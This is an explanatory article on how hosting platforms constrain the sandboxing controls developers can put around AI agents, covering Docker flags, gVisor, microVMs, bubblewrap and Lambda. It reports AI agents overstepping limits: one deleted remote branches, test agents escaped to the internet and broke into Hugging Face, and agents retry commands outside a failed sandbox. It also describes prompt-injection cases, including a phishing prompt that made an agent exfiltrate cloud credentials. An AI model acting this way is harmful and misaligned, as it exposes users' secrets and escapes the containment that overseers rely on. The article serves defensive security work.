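# How hosting platforms limit the safety controls an AI agent developer can apply

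## What does it take to contain an agent, and which parts does a host control?

An AI agent is a language model in a loop that chooses and carries out actions through tools. Developers call the program around the model the agent loop, or the harness. It sends the model a goal and some context, runs whichever tool the reply names, and feeds the result back, repeating until a reply names no tool. A tool may run shell commands, edit files, query a database or call a service over the internet. Containment means limiting what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. Developers mostly build these limits from operating system features. But many agents run on someone else's platform, where the host (the company or program that runs the layer beneath the developer's code) often doesn't let developers control the operating system.

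The loop has a weakness that ordinary programs lack. Whatever a tool returns goes back into the model's context and can influence its next choice of tool, as Podala Narasimha (2026) notes in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a security framework for agents that manage computer clusters. An attacker who controls some of that content can therefore attempt prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in it for the agent to follow. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate. The model receives the request and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no firm boundary between instruction and data. David C doubts that anyone will ever completely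 eliminate this weakness, and advises developers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, ordinary code that restricts what the system can do.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists three causes of harmful actions besides injection: an agent may exceed what the user wanted out of eagerness to finish the task, misjudge how much an action will affect, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had not seen the last of these in practice when it wrote the list, but its incident log included an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. Limiting what an agent can reach works the same way whatever the cause. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, distinguishes what a model is persuaded to decide from what happens when the decision reaches the operating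 system. An attacker who persuades the model gains nothing if the operating system refuses the action.

### Why approval and training are not enough

The alternative is to ask a person before the agent acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's own machine. At launch it could read files freely but needed approval to write them, run shell commands or use the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, users approved roughly 93% of the prompts. That figure comes from product telemetry, which records what people clicked but doesn't show whether each command was safe. Most commands probably were, so a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, although Anthropic took it as a sign of fatigue.

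Better evidence came in August from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work in a prepared coding environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so real owners might do better, but that does not explain the decline within sessions. A classifier, an automated check on each action, blocked 89% of the same commands but let about one in nine through. Anthropic has since replaced the prompts with the classifier by default on most of its plans.

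The other candidate is training the model to behave well, and Anthropic's second figure is relevant here. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher ran a red-team exercise, a staged attack on the company's own staff. The researcher sent an employee an email that looked like a colleague's request and contained a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

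The 24 successes in 25 attempts show how reliably one prompt worked, but are little evidence about attacks in general. The instruction also came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey, which gave the attack an advantage. Models resist hostile text much better when it is in a web page or a file. Anthropic reports a success rate against its Claude Opus 4.7 model of about 0.1% for single attempts and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, on a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. In the phishing case, though, a model or classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, through a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach and a network rule that blocked the upload.

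*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox. The respondents came largely from a professional network and a university, and the paper treats the result as anecdotal.

### The layers beneath an agent

Whether a developer can set such limits depends on who runs each layer beneath the agent. The table shows who usually runs each layer for three kinds of machine. A serverless function is code that a cloud provider starts on request, on machines the developer does not manage.

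| Layer | What it does | Own server | Rented virtual machine | Serverless function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Supplies processors, memory and network links | Developer | Provider | Provider |
| Hypervisor | Divides one physical machine into virtual ones | Developer, if there is one | Provider | Provider |
| Kernel | Answers every program's requests for files, network and processes | Developer | Developer | Provider |
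| Runtime | Loads and runs code, as a container engine or language interpreter does | Developer | Developer | Provider |
| Process | Holds one running program, with its memory and user identity | Developer | Developer | Provider starts it; the developer's code runs in it |
| Application | Contains the agent loop and its tools | Developer | Developer | Developer |

The column for rented machines follows the definition from NIST, the US standards body, as reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on records. Under that definition, the customer controls the operating system, storage and applications, but not the underlying infrastructure. For Lambda, the serverless service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS's *The Shared Responsibility Model* assigns the operating system and application platform to AWS. The customer is responsible for the code and its access permissions. On a managed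 agent platform, a service that runs the agent loop, the sandbox or both, the provider may also control part of the application layer.

The labels are becoming less reliable guides. AWS now also sells Lambda MicroVMs, which it recommends for running AI-generated code. Each one boots a full Linux system from an image the customer supplies.

The order of the layers matters because a rule restricts only what runs above it. A developer who controls only the application can still decide which tools the agent may call. But if one of those tools runs arbitrary commands, the commands make their own requests to the kernel, and the application's rules don't apply to those requests. Whoever configured the kernel and the network determines what the commands can do.

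### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

A container is a set of processes that share the host's kernel but are isolated from one another by namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a process its own view of files, users, processes or network. Docker, the company behind the best-known container software, also describes control groups, which cap how much memory, processor time and disk traffic the container can use, and capabilities, which split the powers of the administrator account ("root") into separate permissions. Containers also have a filter, seccomp in Linux, that limits which system calls, or requests to the kernel, a program can make. Docker's default filter disables about 44 of more than 300 system calls. Stricter filters soon break software. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 different calls to run without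 problems. Code in a container can therefore still make many kinds of system call to the shared kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can undo the isolation. In April 2026 researchers disclosed one such flaw, Copy Fail, which had been in Linux since 2017. It let code in a default container alter the kernel's in-memory copies of files, which the host and other containers also read. Docker (2026) tightened its default profiles within weeks but said the real fix was a kernel update, which only whoever runs the kernel can install.

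gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel in between. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, a component called the Sentry intercepts each system call and answers it with its own implementation, so that no call passes straight through to the host. The Sentry itself may use only a small set of host calls. An attacker would normally have to break the Sentry first and then find a further flaw that is reachable through that small set. The price is speed. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for developers, puts the overhead at about zero for pure computation and about a factor of two for simple system calls, but at 10 to 200 times for work that opens and closes many files. gVisor also leaves some jobs to the machine around it, namely limits on memory and processor time, and rules about the network.

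A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel that starts in well under a second. AWS built Firecracker, which creates microVMs, for Lambda. Agache and colleagues report that each machine starts in under 125 milliseconds and uses less than 5 MB of extra memory. They achieved this by leaving out features, so Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, the general-purpose program it replaced in their design. Code inside a microVM may use every feature of its own kernel, since Firecracker's designers assume that kernel is already hostile. E2B, which rents out sandboxes on Firecracker, reported that Copy Fail could not reach its hosts for this reason. E2B was describing its own product, but the argument follows from the architecture. A separate kernel still doesn't guarantee containment. gVisor's developers argue that the software that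 imitates hardware for a virtual machine can be more complex than a system call and can have exploitable flaws.

### Two aims behind one word

All of these techniques are called "sandboxing", a word that covers two aims. One is to protect the host and its other customers from the code. The other is to protect the developer's and users' data from the agent.

A host has a strong reason to isolate the code it runs. Agache and colleagues explain that serverless computing is economical because many customers share the same hardware. They calculate that one large server's memory can hold up to 8,000 of the smallest functions, and code that escaped its isolation could expose any of its neighbours. Anthropic is in the same position when it acts as a host. Code that Claude writes in the claude.ai chat service runs in gVisor containers on Anthropic's own infrastructure, where the company says the task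 is to protect that infrastructure and keep tenants apart rather than to protect users' machines.

The second aim needs different measures, because an agent in a flawless microVM can still read every file the developer has put there and send it to any address the network allows. A gVisor sandbox also lets an application read its mapped files and open network connections. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* counts data leaving the sandbox as a flaw only where the configuration was meant to prevent it. Writing that configuration requires knowledge that a host seldom has, such as which files are secret and which destinations the task requires. A host may provide tools for setting these restrictions, or it may leave them entirely to the developer.

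Prasakis similarly distinguishes a "south" boundary, which protects the machine beneath the agent, from a "north" boundary between the agent and the rest of the network. On a laptop, both protect the same person, who owns the machine and the data. On a rented platform, the south boundary mainly protects the provider. The north boundary also protects outsiders, as a recent case showed. Agents that OpenAI was testing chained several vulnerabilities, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

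### The baseline on a machine the developer controls

For a developer who controls the machine, Anthropic's guide gives a hardened command for starting a container, `docker run` with thirteen options.

Three of them remove privileges. `--cap-drop ALL` removes every Linux capability, including the ones for changing network settings and administering the system. `--security-opt no-new-privileges` stops a process from regaining privileges by launching a program that runs with the rights of the file's owner, and `--user 1000:1000` starts the agent as an ordinary user. A second `--security-opt`, with `seccomp=` followed by the path of a profile, loads a system-call filter that the developer chooses. Even Docker's default profile blocks the calls that create new namespaces, which is one reason some sandboxing tools fail inside a container.

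The next group of options controls access to files. `--read-only` prevents writes to the container's root file system. Two `--tmpfs` options provide writable space in memory, with 100 MB for temporary files and 500 MB for the agent's home directory. Anything the agent leaves there disappears when the container stops. Both use the `noexec` setting, so the kernel refuses to launch programs stored there, although an interpreter such as Python can still read a script from the same place. A `-v` option ending in `:ro` lets the agent read the project's code without changing it. For agents that need to edit code, Anthropic suggests an overlay, which collects the changes in a separate layer for review.

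The flags `--memory 2g`, `--cpus 2` and `--pids-limit 100` cap memory, processor time and the number of processes. The process limit stops a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until the machine stalls.

`--network none` cuts off the container's network access, including internet address lookups. The only way out is through a socket, a local channel between programs, which the remaining `-v` option mounts to connect the container to a proxy outside it. The developer can set this proxy to allow only listed destinations, add passwords and keys to requests after they leave the container, and log the traffic. This keeps credentials out of the agent's environment unless the developer mounts them by accident. Anthropic warns against sharing the directories that usually hold cloud and login keys. In this container, the phished employee's agent would have found no credentials file and could have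 reached the attacker's address only if someone had put it on the list.

The thirteen options fall into eight controls when grouped by purpose. Each control corresponds to a question that also applies to other platforms, which may lack Docker's flags.

| Control | In the baseline | Question for any platform |
|---|---|---|
| System-call filter | `seccomp` profile | Which requests can the agent's code make to the kernel? |
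| Dropped privileges | `--cap-drop`, `no-new-privileges`, `--user` | What powers does the code hold, and can it gain more? |
| File limits | `--read-only`, `--tmpfs`, code mounted with `:ro` | What can it read, and what can it change? |
| Egress control | `--network none`, list of destinations at the proxy | Which outside addresses can it contact? |
| Resource limits | `--memory`, `--cpus`, `--pids-limit` | How much can it consume? |
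| Credential placement | Keys added at the proxy, key directories not mounted | Can it read the secrets it uses? |
| Per-session reset | Writable space in memory only | What survives into the next session? |
| Logging | Traffic log at the proxy | What record remains outside the agent's reach? |

Like Anthropic's list, Podala Narasimha's specification for a sandbox on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines, has a non-root user, a read-only root file system, no capabilities, a system-call filter and resource limits. It also adds gVisor and withholds the cluster's access token. Both lists draw on the same established practice for hardening containers, so their agreement is only modest support for these controls. Neither includes measurements of how much each control helps contain a real agent.

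All thirteen options require the right to issue the command. Docker warns that only trusted users should control its background service, because anyone who controls it can start a container that includes the host's entire file system and alter it without restriction. A provider with thousands of customers on shared machines cannot give them that right, so it sets the options itself, offers a narrower version of them, or does without them.

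### Four states of a control

On a given platform, each of the eight controls is in one of four states. It is fixed if the host imposes it and the developer cannot change it, as with a system-call filter that the provider applies to all customers. It is settable if the developer can choose its value, perhaps within bounds. It is absent if the danger exists on the platform but the host does not limit it and the developer cannot. A control on outbound traffic, for instance, is absent if an agent can contact any address and the service has no setting to restrict this. A control is not applicable if there is nothing for it to act on. For example, a system-call filter does not apply to a program in WebAssembly, a portable instruction format whose programs reach the outside only through functions the host supplies, because such a program makes no system calls of its own.

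An absent control leaves a gap that the developer has to close somewhere else, but a control that is not applicable creates no gap itself. The states record who decides, not how strong the protection is, so a provider's fixed filter may be stricter than anything the developer would have written. One control can also be in two states at once. For example, on Lambda as Agache and colleagues described it in 2020, the customer chose a function's memory limit, and AWS allotted processor time and network throughput in proportion to it.

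## Why do sandboxing tools fail inside someone else's container?

A developer who cannot set the outer container's options can try to build a second, smaller sandbox inside it, around the commands the agent runs. On Linux, the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both do this with bubblewrap, an open-source program whose command is `bwrap`. Bubblewrap doesn't need administrator rights, but it does need the kernel to create namespaces, which whoever runs the outer container often forbids.

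### How bubblewrap builds a sandbox

A sandboxing tool creates the user namespace first because creating a mount, process or network namespace requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a capability that covers much of what root can do. A process can create a user namespace without that capability, and inside it the process counts as root and may create the others. *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction*, a 2025 explanation from the makers of Ubuntu Linux, calls this root status "fictitious", since the kernel still checks access to anything outside the namespace against the real user's permissions.

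bubblewrap next creates a mount namespace, which holds the sandbox's own file tree. The program's manual page, Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, describes the tree as empty at first and held in memory, so it disappears when the last process in the sandbox exits. The caller then adds directories one by one. For example, `--ro-bind /usr /usr` makes the installed programs readable but not writable. If the caller leaves out the directory with the cloud keys, the agent's command cannot open it, because for that command it does not exist.

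The remaining namespaces are optional. A process namespace hides every process outside the sandbox, and a new copy of `/proc`, the directory where Linux reports on running processes, lists only those inside. A network namespace has no connection to the outside. Claude Code then adds a relay from the sandbox to a proxy on the same machine, and the proxy checks each host name against a list.

The source file *bubblewrap.c* lists the capabilities this setup uses, which include CAP_SYS_ADMIN and those needed to change the root directory, configure the network and switch user identity. Before it starts the agent's command, bubblewrap drops these capabilities, sets the no-new-privileges flag and loads any seccomp filter the caller supplied.

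The caller still has to set the sandbox's policy. Debian's *Bubblewrap*, a copy of the project's README, warns that the level of protection depends entirely on the arguments the caller passes. For example, Claude Code by default lets a sandboxed command write only to the project and a temporary directory, but lets it read almost the whole computer. Anthropic notes that this includes credential files unless the user denies access.

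### Where the host refuses

A host can stop bubblewrap at several steps, and the errors look much alike. The exact wording varies between versions.

| Step | What stops it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Create the user namespace | A kernel setting, a system-call filter or an AppArmor rule | `No permissions to create a new namespace` |
| Map user identities into it | An AppArmor rule | `setting up uid map: Permission denied` |
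| Create other namespaces without a user namespace | Lack of CAP_SYS_ADMIN | `Creating new namespace failed: Operation not permitted` |
| Mount a new `/proc` | An unprivileged outer container | `Can't mount proc on /newroot/proc: Operation not permitted` |

Docker's default system-call filter blocks almost the whole sequence. It blocks `clone` and `unshare` when they would create namespaces, as well as `mount` and `pivot_root`, the call that switches to the new file tree. Docker's documentation shows that creating a user namespace works once the filter is off, but only the person who starts the container can turn it off.

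Running a sandboxing tool as root inside the container doesn't necessarily help. When started by root, bubblewrap doesn't create a user namespace, on the assumption that root already has the necessary privileges, but root in a container often lacks CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Codex's sandbox failed for this reason until a March 2026 change, *fix(linux-sandbox): always unshare bwrap userns (#13624)*, made it request a user namespace every time. The change works only where the host permits user namespaces.

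The refusal can be confusing. In April 2024, a developer tried to run Podman, a container tool that can work without root, on CodeBuild, AWS's service for compiling and testing software. CodeBuild can run jobs on Lambda or on EC2, AWS's rented virtual machines. AWS's documentation said that the Lambda option did not support Docker and suggested tools that need no root permissions, such as Podman. But Podman failed there with `cannot clone: Operation not permitted`. On EC2, it failed with the same error unless CodeBuild's "privileged mode" was on.

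Since the tool was the same each time, the comparison points to the host's settings as the cause, although it doesn't show whether a missing capability or a filter was responsible. Podman "needs no root" only in the sense that it doesn't need root on the host. It still needed the kernel to create a user namespace. Privileged mode let the inner container run on EC2, but only by removing most of the outer container's restrictions. Lambda didn't give the developer that option. This is one person's report, and AWS may have changed the service since.

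### Cursor and Ubuntu's AppArmor rule

AppArmor is a Linux security module that applies a profile of permitted actions to each program, usually identified by its file path. Recent versions of Ubuntu use it to decide which programs may create user namespaces. In *Agent CLI*, a thread started in May 2026 on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes how this restriction stopped the sandbox in Cursor's command-line agent from working on a shared computing cluster. The sandbox failed its startup check with the message `Failed to unshare namespaces: EPERM`, where `EPERM` is the kernel's code for "operation not permitted". A plain `bwrap` command worked on the same machine under the same account.

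Cursor's staff traced the difference to the AppArmor profile they shipped for their sandbox program. They had commented out the line granting `userns`, the right to create user namespaces, so that the profile would also load on older versions of AppArmor. On newer versions with Ubuntu's restriction active, a program's profile must include that line. The proper fix was to edit the profile, but the user didn't have permission to do so.

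Another user in the thread had the same problem on an Ubuntu server, but with root access. The kernel log showed a slightly different refusal, in which AppArmor let the process create a user namespace but moved it into a restrictive profile that denied it CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Without that capability, the process couldn't use the namespace to build a sandbox. Because this user had root, Cursor's staff could suggest either turning off the restriction for the whole machine, which they called a security regression, or adding the missing permission for Cursor's program alone.

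The cluster user had to ask the administrators to change the profile, and they were reluctant. The user later reported running Cursor without its sandbox, or using Codex instead. Codex also had trouble with path-based rules. Ubuntu's exception covered `/usr/bin/bwrap`, so it no longer applied when Codex began to use a bundled copy of bubblewrap at another path. OpenAI fixed this by having Codex use the system's copy whenever there is one.

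### Why hosts forbid user namespaces

User namespaces let people build sandboxes without root, but they also give ordinary users access to parts of the kernel that only root could previously reach. *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10* (Loutfi, 2023) explains that even if the namespace code itself has no bugs, anyone who can create a user namespace and count as root inside it can exploit a flaw in those parts. Loutfi cites a Google report in which 44% of the exploits submitted to a Google reward programme required unprivileged user namespaces. The proportion among real attacks may differ, but 44% is large enough to explain the caution about user namespaces.

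On a machine shared by many customers, the provider and the other tenants bear most of that risk, while only one developer benefits from a tighter sandbox around one agent. The host would also have to loosen protections that work. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security research, cites a finding that capabilities, seccomp and mandatory access control (which includes AppArmor) prevent privilege escalation better than containers' isolation techniques do. These same protections stop bubblewrap. The argument against loosening them is weaker where each customer has a separate kernel in a microVM.

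Linux distributions differ on whether to allow unprivileged user namespaces by default. Debian allows them, and its *bubblewrap kernel requirements* describes the choice as "a trade-off between different security risks", because disabling them makes some kernel attacks harder but also stops bubblewrap and web browsers from building their sandboxes. Ubuntu chose to permit them program by program, and at first planned no exception for bubblewrap. Its bug-tracker entry, *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default*, explains that `bwrap` can launch any program in a new user namespace. This ability also makes `bwrap` useful to a coding agent.

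The security firm Qualys found three ways around Ubuntu's rule. Ubuntu's own example of a bypass is to start `busybox`, a general-purpose shell that is installed by default and has permission to create user namespaces. Ubuntu replies that imperfect protection is better than none, and that programs which cannot launch such a shell still benefit. This defence is fair for a web browser or a document viewer, but less convincing for a coding agent, which runs shell commands as part of its ordinary work.

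Bubblewrap could once run where user namespaces were off if an administrator installed it "setuid root", meaning that it ran with root's rights no matter who started it. Debian lists three vulnerabilities from this arrangement, the latest from 2026, and bubblewrap now refuses to run that way.

### What agents do when the sandbox fails

Claude Code's shell sandbox, which is off by default, uses bubblewrap. Inside an unprivileged container, bubblewrap cannot mount a new `/proc`, so Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* directs users to the `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting. With this setting, the sandbox reuses the container's existing `/proc`, so sandboxed commands can see process information that a new `/proc` would hide. Anthropic says the option "considerably weakens security" and should be used only where something else enforces isolation. Even with this setting, bubblewrap must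 create a mount namespace, so it fails on hosts that block namespaces altogether.

If a required program such as bubblewrap is missing, or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code by default runs the agent's commands without a sandbox. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* said that it "shows a warning and runs commands without sandboxing". The October version of that sentence no longer mentions a warning, but Claude Code may still show one. If the user has set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true, Claude Code exits at startup instead of running commands unsandboxed.

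When bubblewrap is present but the kernel refuses its requests, as in someone else's container, each sandboxed command fails with an error. Claude analyses the failure and may retry the command outside the sandbox, using the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter. In manual mode the user must approve the retry, and in auto mode a classifier decides. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the retry runs without a prompt. An existing rule that allows the command also approves its retry. A prompt is a weak substitute for the sandbox, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

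Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false disables the retry. A developer who wants every shell command either sandboxed or stopped needs both settings and an empty list of excluded commands. Even then, the sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools and the local servers that supply it with extra tools run outside it.

Codex warns at startup if bubblewrap cannot create user namespaces. *Platform sandboxing details*, from older Codex documentation, advised people whose sandbox failed in Docker to configure the container to provide the protection they wanted, then run Codex with the `danger-full-access` option, which turns off its own sandbox. This is sensible advice for someone who controls the container's configuration, but a developer on a managed platform can turn off Codex's sandbox without being able to configure the container to replace it.

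### Failing open and failing closed

A control fails open if the program carries on without it, and fails closed if the program stops. The sandboxing tool bubblewrap fails closed, exiting with an error if it cannot create the namespaces, switch to the new file tree or drop its capabilities. It does this even when the caller has declared that it isn't using bubblewrap as a security boundary. The setup fails open only if the agent software that calls bubblewrap is written to carry on after the error and run the command without a sandbox.

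There is a reasonable case for that choice. An agent that refuses to start is useless to someone whose container already provides enough isolation, and many people run agents where bubblewrap cannot work. `failIfUnavailable`, for example, makes Claude Code exit on every native Windows machine, because its sandbox does not support native Windows. Refusing to start may also lead people to remove the sandbox themselves, as the Cursor user did. And someone who approves commands one at a time still has that check without the sandbox.

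The argument for failing closed is that people take more risks when they believe the sandbox is there. They grant broader permissions, leave credentials in readable places and stop watching. A warning helps only if someone reads it, and no one is at the screen when an agent runs as a scheduled job. If the tool fails open, the same configuration file can also produce a sandboxed agent on a laptop and an unsandboxed one in a hosted container, and the difference is easy to miss.

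Either default is defensible for an interactive tool on a developer's own machine. For an unattended agent on someone else's platform, failing closed is better, since the downside is a job that visibly doesn't run. Anthropic comes close to this position by presenting `failIfUnavailable` as a setting for managed deployments that require sandboxing, but the developer has to know that the setting exists.

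A sandboxing tool can also fall back to a weaker control. When the kernel refused to create a user namespace, one change to Codex made it skip the read-only mounts and rely on Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process restrict itself. Codex later kept its Landlock mode only as an opt-in.

### Controls that need no special privilege

A process without root can load a seccomp filter on itself after setting the no-new-privileges flag. The kernel then runs the filter at every system call the process makes. The filter can examine the call's number and numeric arguments, but not data stored elsewhere in memory, such as a file name or network address. Because it can't read addresses, it can't allow connections to one server and block connections to another, but it can block a whole type of socket (a communication channel). Docker's default profile now does this for the type that exposed the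 Copy Fail flaw.

Apache Magpie, an open-source project, documents how Claude Code's filter can block signed Git commits. Signing a commit can require a Unix socket, which lets programs on one machine communicate, to reach the program that holds the key. The filter rejects every Unix socket before the kernel considers any file path, so signed commits still failed when the sandbox had access to the relevant directories. The project's instructions are to run those commands outside the sandbox, where the filter doesn't apply.

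Landlock supplies some of what seccomp lacks. A process uses it to declare which directories it and its children may read or write, and the kernel enforces the list from then on. Newer versions also restrict TCP ports and some communication between processes. But Landlock doesn't cover UDP or ICMP, two other kinds of network traffic. It also can't filter by host name, so a rule that opens port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, allows connections on that port to every server on the internet.

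*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) explores how much of a sandbox one can build from these parts without root, control groups or mandatory namespaces. Landlock and a seccomp filter enforce the fixed rules. For decisions that depend on details, such as the address in a connection request, the kernel pauses the call and notifies a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the sandboxed program cannot swap in another address after the check. This allows rules for individual hosts and for UDP. Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and in the paper's comparison it started and finished 44 times faster than Docker.

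Sandlock is weakest at limiting resources. Without control groups, its supervisor has to count memory by watching the calls that request it, which misses some growth. Wang and Zheng consider this adequate for buggy programs but recommend control groups against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine's resources. Sandlock also refuses to run without Landlock features that require Linux 6.12 or later, so developers on a hosted platform can use it only if the provider has chosen a kernel with those features.

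The provider can also disable these mechanisms. Debian's copy of the bubblewrap README gives the example of a browser that uses seccomp to confine its child processes. If an outer sandbox blocks the `seccomp` call, the browser cannot apply its restrictions. So a feature that needs "no special privilege" works without root rights, but only if the host allows it.

Even where they work, seccomp and Landlock run inside the kernel they help to protect, so Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities from the threats Sandlock is meant to stop. In July 2026, Red Hat tested the consequences with three copies of the same coding agent on its OpenShift platform. One ran in OpenShell, an NVIDIA sandbox that combines Landlock, dropped privileges and a proxy that blocks unlisted destinations. Another ran in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and the third had both. On each copy, the testers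 ran a command that sent secrets to an outside server and a program that exploited Copy Fail.

OpenShell blocked the theft of secrets but not the kernel exploit, which compromised the host. The virtual machine stopped the exploit but did not prevent the theft. Only the copy with both protections withstood both attacks. Red Hat sells the virtual-machine product, and two attacks are too few to show how often each defence would hold in general. Still, the result fits the two aims of sandboxing, which are to protect the host and to protect the data.

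### Why a developer cannot simply start a microVM

A microVM inside the hosted environment would give the agent a separate kernel, but it needs the processor's virtualization features (VT-x on Intel, AMD-V on AMD). These let a hypervisor run a guest kernel directly on the processor and regain control when the guest attempts something that would affect the rest of the machine. Linux exposes these features to programs through KVM, an interface that appears as the file `/dev/kvm`. Firecracker cannot start a microVM without it.

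A container on a physical server has access to the virtualization interface only if the provider passes it through from the host. In a virtual machine, the provider's hypervisor already controls the processor's virtualization features, so the processor appears to lack them unless the provider turns on nested virtualization, which reproduces them for the guest. The provider's hypervisor must then handle attempts by the hypervisor inside the guest to manage the processor, which slows the guest and gives a hostile one more hypervisor code to attack.

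A developer with root access to a rented virtual machine can change its kernel and load any filter or profile, but cannot enable a processor feature that the hypervisor hides. An emulator can imitate a processor in software without such features, but it runs far more slowly, and the agent's isolation then depends on the emulator and the kernel beneath it. The practical alternative is to have the provider start the second virtual machine, as AWS does with Lambda MicroVMs and E2B does with its sandboxes.

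## Which controls survive in a serverless function?

AWS runs every Lambda function in a Firecracker microVM, so a developer who runs an agent in a Lambda function gets a separate kernel by default. But the developer has little control over what happens inside that microVM. AWS now calls ordinary Lambda functions Event Functions, to distinguish them from Web Functions, which serve web traffic, and from the newer Lambda MicroVMs.

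### One request to a function

Suppose a company offers an agent that answers questions about spreadsheets. The agent loop runs in a Lambda function, which is triggered when a customer uploads a file with a question. One of the agent's tools runs Python code that the model writes.

AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle* describes how Lambda creates an environment when none is ready. Lambda downloads the developer's code and starts an execution environment, which holds that code, a language runtime and a writable directory, `/tmp`. It next runs the setup code, which might import libraries or open a database connection, and normally allows ten seconds for this. It then passes the request to the handler, the part of the developer's code that processes a single event. Here, the handler calls the model, runs the Python and returns an answer.

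Lambda then freezes the environment instead of destroying it. When another request for the same function arrives, Lambda can thaw the environment and call the handler again without repeating the setup, which is called a "warm start". AWS reports that cold starts, which need a new environment, typically make up less than 1% of invocations. In a busy service, nearly every request runs in an environment that has already handled another request. AWS shuts environments down every few hours, even if they are in constant use.

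### What one request leaves for the next

Objects that the code created outside the handler and everything in `/tmp` survive a warm start, and unfinished background processes resume where they stopped.

In the spreadsheet service, the model's Python might save a cleaned-up copy of the first customer's file in `/tmp`. If the next request comes from a different customer, the code written for that request can list the directory and open the copy. Prompt injection makes the problem worse, because a hidden instruction in one spreadsheet could make the agent start a background process that resumes during the next customer's request and reads that customer's file. This attack matters even if no one has carried it out, because it needs only behaviour that AWS documents.

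When a function fails or times out, Lambda restarts the runtime but leaves the contents of `/tmp` in place.

According to AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies*, Lambda never reuses an environment for another AWS customer or another version of the function. The customer here is the developer's company, not the people who use its agent. By default, simultaneous requests never share an environment, but successive requests may, although AWS's FAQ describes Event Functions as isolating each request in its own environment.

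AWS advises developers not to keep user data in the environment. If they can't avoid it, AWS suggests considering a separate function, or a separate version of the function, for each user. Clearing `/tmp` at the start of each request is easier, but it leaves any background processes running, so the handler would also have to find and stop every process it didn't start. That is manageable when the developer wrote all the code, and much harder when a model writes some of it. Separate functions are more reliable, but the developer has to create and maintain one per user.

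### The role's credentials

A function gets access to other AWS services through an execution role, a set of permissions that the developer attaches to it. Lambda obtains temporary keys for the role and normally places them in environment variables, where AWS's libraries look for them. Programs that the function starts inherit these variables by default, so Python code written by the model can print the keys or call an AWS library that uses them. Extensions, which are helper processes such as monitoring tools, also share the function's keys.

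The developer could start the Python process with no environment variables. This prevents accidental leaks, but on Linux a process can usually use `/proc` to read the environment variables that another process of the same user started with. A tool like bubblewrap could hide `/proc`, but it needs namespaces, which hosts often block.

AWS recommends that developers encrypt sensitive values, such as database passwords, before storing them in environment variables, and decrypt them in the function's code. This protects the values from someone who can read only the function's configuration, but not from code running inside the function, which has the same role as the handler and can decrypt them too.

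The developer does control what the role permits. If the role can read only one storage folder, someone who steals its keys can read only that folder. But the function uses the same role whoever makes the request. If the spreadsheet agent's role can read every customer's files, code running for one customer can read them all. Unless a policy restricts where the keys work, a thief can also use them from another machine until they expire.

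### Checking the list of limits

*Run builds on Amazon Lambda compute* gives a short list of what Lambda doesn't support for CodeBuild, the AWS build service whose Lambda mode couldn't run Podman. Most of these limits also apply to ordinary Lambda functions, but those functions can connect to private networks.

| Limit in CodeBuild's Lambda mode | Does it apply to an ordinary function? |
|---|---|
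| No tools that need root | Yes |
| No Docker | Yes, in effect |
| No privileged mode | Yes. This is a CodeBuild setting, and functions have no equivalent |
| Writes only to `/tmp` | Yes, for local storage. The developer can set its size from 512 MB to 10,240 MB and can attach a network file system |
| No run longer than 15 minutes | Yes, by default |
| No connection to a private network | No. The developer can connect a function to one |

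The entry on root is based on AWS's guide to container images, which describes "a default Linux user with least-privileged permissions" (quoted by a forum user, refined-addition-53644, 2022). The entry on Docker is an inference. Docker needs privileges that the default user lacks, so a function presumably can't run it, even when the function is packaged as a container image. In its guide *Sandboxes (AWS Lambda MicroVMs)*, Serverless, the maker of a deployment tool, directs developers who need privileged capabilities to MicroVMs instead.

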